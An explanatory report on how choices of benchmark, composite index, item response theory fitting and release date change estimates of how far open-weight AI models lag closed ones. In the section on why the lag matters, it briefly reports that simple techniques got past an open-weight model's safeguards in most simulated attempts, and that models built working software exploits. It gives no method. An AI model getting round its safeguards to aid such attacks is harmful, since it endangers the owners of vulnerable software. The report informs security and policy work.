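# How measurement choices change estimates of the open-weight reasoning lag

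## What the lag is and what goes into an estimate

The open-weight lag is the time between when a closed AI model first reaches some level of performance and when a freely downloadable model matches it. Researchers, companies and government institutes estimate it from test scores and release dates, and report it in days or months. Estimates published in 2026 range from 2.2 months to about ten, with the highest coming from some tests whose questions remain private. For the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated 2.2 months in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found eight. The research group Epoch AI found an average of four months.

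### The models and the tests

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as parameters for the strength of the connections in the model's network. Together they largely determine what the model produces from a given input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, stays under its developer's control, and users can reach it only through an app or a programming interface (API).

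The standard definition of open source requires more than open weights, including an account of the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with one. This hardly matters for the lag, which ends when people can run the model, whether or not they could rebuild it.

A more important difference is that a closed model's score measures a whole service, while an open-weight model's score measures a set of weights and whatever software the tester runs them with. This follows from the definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), which describes a closed model as a hidden procedure that may combine several models and process the text before and after they run. Mozilla notes in its own ranking that the scores for two leading closed models, Fable 5 and Sol, are for deployed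 systems that can fall back on other models.

Most of the models in these comparisons are reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The first that the public could use was OpenAI's o1-preview, in September 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that using extra computing power for intermediate steps has brought particularly large gains on complex tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science. One model can therefore have several scores, depending on how long the tester lets it work. For example, the table behind Epoch AI's estimate has separate rows for GPT-5.2 at low, medium, high and extra-high effort.

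The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. The usual score is the percentage of tasks a model solves. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that some benchmarks have exact answers or a mechanical check, such as running a program the model has written against a set of tests. Others have open-ended tasks, which another language model often marks. CAISI's suite ranges from competition mathematics to 285 difficult hacking challenges.

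### Why people want the number

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag in computer security as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall open weights once others have copied them. The institute estimates the lag at four to seven months for two open-weight models from the spring and early summer of 2026.

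One such window has since opened and closed. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete software exploits on its own. Anthropic at first gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build such exploits, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic published that analysis and sells closed models, so it has an interest in the findings. But a separate investigation, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, also found that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

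A measured lag is the length of a lead that has already ended, so it is an uncertain guide for a defender who wants to know how long today's lead will last. AISI acknowledged this limitation of its own figure, which covered closed models up to February 2026 and could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made.

The lag matters to companies commercially because it is roughly how long a customer who wants a given quality must buy it from a closed developer. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on one index and cost 60% as much. A customer satisfied with what closed models could do last spring may see no reason to pay more for the closed leader.

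The lag also matters for national policy. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and to assess the state of international competition. A lag of two months would suggest that limits on exporting AI chips to China have done little to slow Chinese developers, and a lag of eight months would suggest a larger effect, though neither figure shows what the lag would have been without the limits. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, and the lag differs by country. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that the leading Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models, while the leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

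### The formula

An estimate of the lag compares two frontiers. A frontier is the best score that a group of models has reached so far, drawn as a line that steps up at each new record and otherwise stays flat. Most releases set no record. Of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracked, 23 moved the open-weight frontier.

For any score *s*, the lag is

lag(*s*) = date the first open-weight model reached *s* − date the first closed model reached *s*

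where "reached" means scored *s* or higher. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. The difference is 130 days, which is the lag that Raschka gives for R1.

The score gap is a different quantity:

score gap(*t*) = best closed score on date *t* − best open-weight score on date *t*

On a chart of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the open-weight and closed frontiers, and the score gap is the vertical distance. GLM-5.3 illustrates both. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it 160 on an index of cybersecurity tests in October 2026, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Counting back from October to those two models gives the lag of six to seven months that Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best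 closed models had reached 171 by October, so the score gap was 11 points (own subtraction, from the scores of 23 October 2026).

A lag in months is easy to understand, whereas 11 points on one index may not be comparable to 11 points on another. But the same score gap corresponds to a shorter lag when closed models improve quickly, even if the open-weight models are no better.

Mythos Preview scored 165 on the same index, five points above GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 had therefore not caught up by score, although Fasano and colleagues had good grounds for saying that it could perform the same kind of feat. A lag is always relative to a stated level of capability, and building a complete exploit is a lower level than scoring 165.

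### An example with five models

Suppose three closed models and two open-weight models come out in one year, and a single benchmark covers all five. The names and numbers are invented.

| Model | Type | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | closed | 1 January | 40 |
| C2 | closed | 1 April | 55 |
| O1 | open-weight | 1 June | 45 |
| C3 | closed | 1 September | 70 |
| O2 | open-weight | 1 November | 60 |

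The closed frontier stands at 40 from January, 55 from April and 70 from September. The open-weight frontier stands at 45 from June and 60 from November. Both are staircases, and the distance between two staircases changes abruptly with the height at which one measures it:

| Score | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | C1, 1 January | O1, 1 June | 5 months |
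| 45 | C2, 1 April | O1, 1 June | 2 months |
| 50 | C2, 1 April | O2, 1 November | 7 months |
| 55 | C2, 1 April | O2, 1 November | 7 months |
| 60 | C3, 1 September | O2, 1 November | 2 months |
| 65 | C3, 1 September | none yet | at least 3 months by 1 December |

The same five models support three correct readings of the lag. An analyst who measures it at each open-weight model's own score on its release day gets two months both times, and might conclude that the lag is short and steady. Measuring at a fixed score of 50 gives seven months, and averaging over all levels above 40 and up to 60 gives 4.5 months.

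The release-day reading is biased toward short lags. O2 was the first open-weight model to reach each level above 45, up to 60, and closed models first reached the higher levels later. The reading uses O2's own score, the top of that range, so it gives the shortest of all the lags that O2 ended. It is also sensitive to small changes in score. If O2 had scored 55, its nearest closed equivalent would have been C2 and its lag seven months. At 56, the equivalent would have been C3 and the lag two months.

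The estimate also depends on the date it is made. O2 was two months behind on 1 November. On 1 December the lag was three months, because O2 was still the best open-weight model and C3 had reached its score three months before. Raschka puts the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December. The model had not changed, but another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release.

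In the last row of the table, no open-weight model has reached 65, so the formula gives only a minimum lag, which grows every day. Such rows are easy to drop, but an estimate without them counts only the leads that have ended and may miss some of the longest.

The score gap is 10 points from June through August, rises to 25 on 1 September, and returns to 10 on 1 November.

### Six choices

Replacing the invented models with real ones requires six choices, made roughly in this order. Each can change the result, even in the small example.

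1. The analyst picks the tests. Suppose that on a second test O2 scores 52 and the other four models score as before. O2 is two months behind on the original test and seven months behind on the new one.

2. With more than one test, the analyst has to combine them or report each separately. O2's average over the two tests is 56. Among the closed models only C3 has scored that high, so the combined lag is two months. Averaging the two lags would have given 4.5.

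3. Cost may or may not count. If C3 spends far more per task than O2 does, a spending limit could remove C3 from the comparison. O2 would then be the first model of either type to reach 60, and at that score the open-weight side would have no lag at all.

4. Somebody has to decide which closed models belong on the frontier. Raschka counts only those open to the public, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a closed model scoring 60 had been in the hands of a few partners since 1 July, counting it would double O2's lag at that score, from two months to four.

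5. A model can have several release dates. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 before it published the weights, for instance, and AISI put off testing the model until they were out. If O2 had been available in an app from 1 October, its lag at 60 would be one month by the app's date and two by the date of the weights.

6. Last comes the conversion into months. The example has already produced answers of two, seven and 4.5 months by different ways of counting. Another way is to draw a straight line through the closed frontier, which rises 30 points in the eight months from C1 to C3, or 3.75 points a month. At that rate the 10-point score gap in November is worth about 2.7 months.

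## How the lag differs from one test to another

The choice of test alone can change the estimated lag by more than a year. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were 6 months behind the best closed ones on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 20 months behind on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When Epoch AI revisited the result in 2025, it gave the range as 5 to 22 months. TIME reported the 2024 finding as a lag of about one year.

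Estimates for reasoning models show a similar spread, with the time open-weight models took to match o1-preview, released in September 2024, depending on the test. Raschka's figure of 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 applies to one index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used a group of tests typical of that period, including competition mathematics and the obscure expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. R1 fell short of o1-preview on those tests, and DeepSeek needed an updated version, 8.5 months after o1-preview, to close the gap. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) found that no open-weight model had caught up after 11 months on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that a model solves by writing code.

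### Public and private tests

*How far behind are open models?* (2026), by the team behind WeirdML, later extended the comparison to 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. It found that open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

To get these figures, the team measured the lag at a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. If the same two models came up at several thresholds of one benchmark, the team counted the pair only once. This produced about 110 data points. The team drew one smoothed curve through the points from private benchmarks and another through the points from public benchmarks.

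The method works only if each benchmark has results for every important model, which is rare. Suppose an open-weight model from March would have scored 50%, but nobody tested it, and the next one to score 50% came out in July. The estimated lag at that threshold would be four months too long. Similarly, a missing closed model makes the estimate too short. The team therefore rejected a data point if a major model was missing and would probably have changed the estimated lag significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgments, and the team overruled some of them, always to accept a data point that Opus had rejected. Another team could reasonably have accepted a different set of data points, and it is hard to say whether that would lengthen or shorten the estimated lag.

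The team attributes the shorter lag on public tests to developers of open-weight models leaving some benchmark questions in their training data, training towards the tests, or both. Closed developers can do the same, so this explanation requires that open-weight developers do it more. The team also suspects that the lag is longer on real work than on any of these tests, because large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. They label this as speculation. Cloutier and colleagues support it with one anecdote, in which Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their selected tests, but their own firm still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute that preference partly to Anthropic's better software around the model.

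There is a less interesting explanation for some of the difference, which is that the public and private scores come from different kinds of evaluators. The study includes an audit of who ran each test, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and the team lightly edited. It sorts the benchmarks as follows:

| Source of the scores | Public tests | Private tests |
|---|---|---|
| One independent evaluator ran every model in the same way | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR Time Horizons |
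| Mostly the same, with a reservation | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Largely developers' own or submitted scores, or settings that differ | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | none |

All four benchmarks in the bottom row are public, and developers who report their own scores tend to choose settings that suit their model. Humanity's Last Exam has a similar problem. The team's main source had almost no Chinese open-weight models for that test, so the team added five by hand, and every open-weight data point on it comes from those self-reported scores. If the scores are too high, open-weight models appear to reach each threshold too early, which makes the lag measured on public benchmarks too short.

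The known problems with private tests mostly make the lag look longer than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own service. They instead use the open-weight model through another hosting company that promises to keep no data, as Epoch AI, the WeirdML team and the evaluation group METR all do. Such hosts sometimes run a model with subtle faults that lower its score, and testers may not notice.

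Testers generally have to run closed models through the developer's own service. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore calls its ARC-AGI puzzles "semi-private", because nobody can download them but closed developers receive them during the test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of the problems. If either kind of access has raised closed models' scores, those models appear to reach the thresholds earlier than they really did.

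These problems all widen the difference between the two groups, so the true difference is probably smaller than the headline figure of four months. A cleaner comparison would use only the top row of the table, which has three public and three private tests. But even those differ in subject. The public ones are science and mathematics questions with short answers, while the private ones include machine-learning code and tasks that METR ranks by how long they take. When the team grouped the benchmarks by subject, reasoning tests had the longest lag, but all three were private, so the team could not tell whether the lag came from the subject or from the tests being private.

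### A shrinking lag on an index, a steady lag on its parts

Both lag curves in the WeirdML team's study are lowest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and have risen since. The trend is nearly the opposite on the best-known index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months.

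In June 2026, Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a straight line through the lags on this index and extended it until it reached zero, on the date in the title, which is meant as a joke. Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18 separate measures that Artificial Analysis publishes. The line through their average lag was almost flat, at just under five months throughout the period. The lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two on the coding measure, but had grown moderately on most of the others.

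Dborin is a founder of Doubleword, a company that runs models for other businesses. The company benefits when customers believe that open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones. The finding that the lag may not be shrinking goes against that interest, which makes it somewhat more credible.

The two results are compatible because an index combines scores before dates are compared, whereas Dborin's average is taken over lags calculated separately for each test. In the earlier example with invented models, O2 was two months behind by the first method and 4.5 months behind by the second. A very high score on one test can also hide a lag on the other. If O2 had scored 90 instead of 60 on the first test and still 52 on the second, its average would have been 71, one point above the best closed model's. The index would then show no lag, even though O2 would still be seven months behind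 on the second test.

A large improvement in one subject has little effect on an average of 18 lags. The coding lag fell by about 13.5 months, which lowers the average by 0.75 months. The other 17 lags would each need to grow by about 0.8 months to cancel that drop (own calculation, from the June 2026 figures), which fits Dborin's description of moderate increases in the other subjects. The coding lag is more useful than the index or the average to a company that wants a model to write code.

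The straight line failed as a forecast. Raschka's 93 days for that same date come from a different index by the same company, but the lag was also above zero on the Intelligence Index itself, where EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The line already looked doubtful in June. On yaroslavvb's tracker, the lag had risen from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. A line that reaches zero in December also implies that open-weight models take the lead in January, which would be odd if they were falling further behind on most of the individual measures.

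### Saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models answer nearly every question correctly. Cloutier and colleagues see this as normal for a successful benchmark. Its makers design it to distinguish between the models available at the time, and developers then improve their models on it until it no longer does.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on nine benchmarks, some of them saturated, and compared it with three closed models, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The table below gives the highest closed score on each test. The score gaps are our own calculations from CAISI's table of 8 July 2026.

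| Test | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 97.8 | 98.7 | 0.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 95.5 | 97.7 | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | science | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| FrontierScience | science | 74.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | cybersecurity | 39.3 | 70.5 | 31.2 |
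| ExploitBench | cybersecurity | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| PortBench | software | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |

The mathematics scores provide almost no evidence about which model is better. OTIS AIME has 30 problems, so a gap of 1.4 points is less than half a problem. CAISI also gave the models an answer-format instruction supplied by Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer. Without it, the mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower, a larger difference than the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed model. On SMT 2025, GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos Preview, 97.8 to 95.0.

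On PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and its score is the share of hidden checks the new version passes. Mythos Preview scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2. The 38.4-point gap is about seven times the combined uncertainty CAISI gives for the two scores (own calculation). On its own uncontaminated software test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly below Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

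PortBench is the only one of the nine tests that CAISI keeps private, but the gaps on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, which are public, are nearly as wide. The PortBench result therefore may not be another case of public tests making open-weight models look better than they are. GLM-5.2 scored below 50 on all three tests, which left plenty of room for a better model to score higher. Some of the difference between public and private tests in the WeirdML team's study may also come from how much room the tests left, since its public group includes old tests such as MMLU, on which models were already scoring near the maximum.

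A wide score gap can occur with a short lag. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and similar overall to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. The lag was therefore shorter in cybersecurity, even though cybersecurity tests had two of the three widest score gaps in the table. Closed models' jump in April 2026 widened the score gap immediately, but it lengthens the lag only as months pass without an open-weight model matching it.

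Saturation also makes the lag unstable. When closed models' scores have almost stopped rising, a small difference in score becomes a difference of many months in the lag. Suppose the best closed model scores 96% in January and 98% in December on a test with 50 questions. An open-weight model that scores 96% in December is 11 months behind, but if it got one more question right, it would be level.

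Cloutier and colleagues avoid this by using a new set of tests for each period. For the current period they chose tests of long office and programming tasks, and found that Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. They conclude that open-weight models now catch up faster than in the o1-preview period, when it took them 8.5 months. This may well be right, but the tests changed along with the models. To separate the effects of the two, someone would have to run the same kind of test across both periods, and most tests do not stay useful for that long.

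### Short tasks and long tasks

Cybersecurity results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show that the lag can differ within one subject. AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or breaking a weak cipher. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty, from tasks for a technically minded beginner to tasks for an expert with more than ten years of experience.

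AISI's long test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. The lag therefore depends on how far into the attack it is measured.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but further behind on the long network test. There it made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that was not at the cybersecurity frontier even when new. DeepSeek's lag on that test is therefore at least seven months, at or above the top of AISI's published range.

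It seems plausible that open-weight models have more trouble with long tasks than with hard ones, since the lag on the short tasks did not change with difficulty. But AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, on the same network. It did significantly worse than the latest closed models there and in writing exploits (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

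In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a very different kind of task, a test of visual and spatial reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so the test was far from saturated for most of that time. The lag is longer than Epoch AI's general average of four months, but the test is small, with 60 photos from three builds. The best score rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points a month, or about three photos if each counts equally (own calculation, from the figures of 23 September 2026). A difference of a few photos could therefore easily change the lag to six or eight months.

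### The case for and against a single test

The main advantage of a single test is that people know what it measures. A network defender can use the finding that GLM-5.2 gets about as far into a simulated company network as Opus 4.5. The average of 18 lags in different subjects has no such practical meaning.

A single test also makes it easier to insist on one evaluator and the same settings. In the discussion of the WeirdML team's study, a reader compared two sets of results on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI had measured Opus 4.6 at 63% and GPT-5.5 at 79%, while the official results were about 69% and 85%. An analyst who took the open-weight score from CAISI and the closed scores from the official list would therefore lower the open-weight model's score relative to the closed ones by about six points.

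The same discussion shows that leaving out scores can change the estimated lag. CAISI had a score of 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, but the team did not want to mix it with results from other settings. The reader calculated that a similar official score would have added lags of about five months at some thresholds and eight to nine months at others. The team agreed that such scores could affect their results, and said they had expected V4 Pro to shorten the lag more than it had so far. According to the reader, the latest Chinese model METR had tested at that point was Kimi K2, from November 2025. A private test run by one careful evaluator can therefore give a long lag partly because the evaluator has not yet tested the newest open-weight models.

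Luck affects an estimate of the lag more when the estimate relies on one test than on many. The first model to reach a threshold is often one that happened to score slightly above its usual level. Evaluators typically run more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early score and lengthens the estimated lag. The WeirdML team acknowledges this bias but did not correct for it.

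A single test is also easier to train for. Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, and Epoch AI warns that small open-weight models are especially likely to have been tuned for particular tests. An analyst who chooses the test after seeing the results can also report widely different lags. In the first half of 2026, an analyst could have claimed a lag of one or two months using Artificial Analysis's coding measure, or ten months using the WeirdML team's private tests.

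## How composite indices combine tests, and what that does to the lag

A composite index combines a model's results on many tests into one number, which reduces the influence of luck and of tuning for a single test. Whoever builds the index must decide how much each test counts and how to treat a model with missing results. CAISI, Epoch AI and the testing company Artificial Analysis make these decisions differently, and the same model can be several months further behind on one index than on another.

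### Item response theory

CAISI and Epoch AI both use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. A student who gets half of a hard exam right may be better than one who gets 80% of an easy exam right, so the percentages alone are misleading. Item response theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and individual benchmark tasks as the questions.

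CAISI uses the simplest version, with one parameter per task. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

CAISI then converts the results into points. On its scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Here are two invented models and three invented tasks on that scale:

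| Task difficulty | Model with capability 1,000 | Model with capability 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 91% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1,400 | 9% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 80% |

The stronger model has ten times the weaker model's odds of solving each task, but their average scores of 80% and 50% differ only fourfold in odds. Both models solve nearly all the easy tasks, which brings their averages closer together. The same thing happens with real models. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. On the hacking test CTF-Archive, they scored 32% and 71%, a difference of about five times in odds (own calculations, from CAISI's table of 1 May 2026).

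A computer estimates the capabilities and difficulties together by searching for the values that best fit the observed successes and failures. Adding 100 points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same, so only the differences between them matter and the zero point is arbitrary.

The main advantage of CAISI's fit over an average is that it handles missing results better. CAISI had no usable result for GPT-5.4 mini on ARC-AGI-2, the hard puzzle test, because of technical problems. Averaging each model's available subjects puts GPT-5.4 mini ahead of V4 Pro, 65.3 to 63.1, because the average leaves out a hard test for GPT-5.4 mini. On the four subjects with results for both models, V4 Pro leads 67.3 to 65.3 (own calculations, from the same table). CAISI's fit accounts for the difficulty of the missing test and also puts V4 Pro ahead, 800 to 749.

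### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind funded that paper, and some of its researchers co-wrote it. Google sells closed models, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

CAISI fits its model to individual tasks, whereas Epoch AI works with each model's overall score on a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

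expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, which is its ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

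A steep benchmark separates models of similar capability more sharply, so it has more influence on their ECI. A percentage point on ARC-AGI counts for roughly 2.6 times as much as one on WeirdML if the two benchmarks are equally noisy (own calculation, from their slopes). Epoch AI also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and noisier ones count for less, but it does not set any of these weights by hand.

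Like CAISI's scale, Epoch AI's has an arbitrary zero and unit. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The uncertainty range around any other model's score shows how uncertain that model's position is relative to those two.

A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%. Scores outside that range give little information about a model's ability, because one that gets 99% could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. A strong new open-weight model can therefore go without an ECI until somebody has run it on enough hard tests. Until then, the measured open-weight frontier stays where it was and the lag appears to grow.

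### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Version 5.0.1 uses nine tests, with weights that the company chooses and publishes in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*:

| Area | Test | Weight | Questions or answers held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | yes |
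| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | no |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | no |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | no |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | no |

A model that gains ten percentage points on FrontierCode gains 1.5 index points, whether it went from 10% to 20% or from 85% to 95%. For AA-Briefcase, judges compare pairs of answers, which produces a rating rather than a percentage. The company converts the rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,800 becomes 65%.

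The choice of subjects affects which models do well. The Artificial Analysis index gives 60% of its weight to tests where the model works through a long job with software tools, such as changing code in a real project (own calculation from the weights above), and it includes no competition mathematics. Mathematics is one of four subjects in CAISI's July 2026 suite, and GLM-5.2 was nearly level with the best closed models on all three mathematics tests CAISI reported. An open-weight developer that had concentrated on mathematics would therefore do better on CAISI's scale than on the Artificial Analysis index.

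The indices also differ in how they treat incomplete results and how they change:

| | CAISI's scale | ECI | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 16 in May 2026, 15 in July | 41 | 9 |
| What decides a test's weight | equal weight for each subject, and for each test within it (May 2026) | slope and noise, estimated from the results | the company |
| Missing results | the fit allows for them | the fit allows for them | an average needs every test |
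| Minimum before a model gets a score | none stated | four scores between 10% and 90% | all nine tests |
| How the index changes | a new fit for each evaluation | a new fit as results come in | new versions with different tests |

The fitting methods that CAISI and Epoch AI use place every model on a single scale from weak to strong. A model that is excellent at code and poor at science therefore gets one score that describes neither ability well. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that highly specialized models may get a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own field.

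### Different lags from the same results

CAISI's fitted scale can give the same lag as an average. It uses a one-parameter model, which, if every AI model has attempted every task, ranks the AI models in the same order as the weighted share of tasks they solved. A lag that counts back from an open-weight model to the first closed model at its level depends only on that order, so it would be the same under CAISI's fit as under an average with the same weights. The distances between the AI models would differ, which matters for methods that draw trend lines through the scores.

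Slopes can change the order. Suppose two tests have the slopes and difficulty of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both are equally noisy, and three invented models take both:

| Model | Type | Release | Shallow test | Steep test | Average | Approximate fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | closed | January | 50% | 50% | 50 | 145.4 |
| B | closed | July | 55% | 65% | 60 | 148.2 |
| O | open-weight | September | 79% | 33% | 56 | 144.6 |

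When the test scores are averaged, O ranks above A, and the first closed model to reach O's level is B, so the lag is two months. On the fitted scale, O's weak result on the steep test outweighs its excellent result on the shallow one, which puts O slightly below A. The same test results then give a lag of eight months.

I would not call either answer wrong.

The average suits a reader who cares about the two tests equally. The fitted score better predicts how the models would do on other tests, provided that one general ability explains most of the results.

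### What refitting does

Epoch AI refits the ECI as new results arrive, so a model's score can change long after its release. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. In the May 2026 table, o3 had risen to 147.3 and GPT-5 was still at 150.0. The gap shrank from 5.8 points to 2.7, although neither model had changed.

Other models' scores also changed between the October 2025 and May 2026 tables. The figures below are this report's own subtractions, using the highest score where the October table lists several settings for one model.

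| Model | October 2025 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.1 | 129.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.2 | 137.6 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 139.6 | 142.2 | +2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 140.5 | 144.7 | +4.2 |
| o4-mini | 143.4 | 146.9 | +3.5 |
| o3 | 144.2 | 147.3 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.1 | 146.7 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 0 |

GPT-5's score could not change, because Epoch AI fixes it at 150. If new results shrink GPT-5's estimated lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scale stretches to keep the two models 20 points apart, and the scores of the models between them rise. This seems to explain most of o3's rise. Its distance above Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew by 22%, and the distances for GPT-4.1, R1 and o4-mini grew by 23% to 27%, roughly as expected if the same stretch moved them all. The distance grew more for Claude Opus 4.1 and less for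 Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their own estimates probably changed as well.

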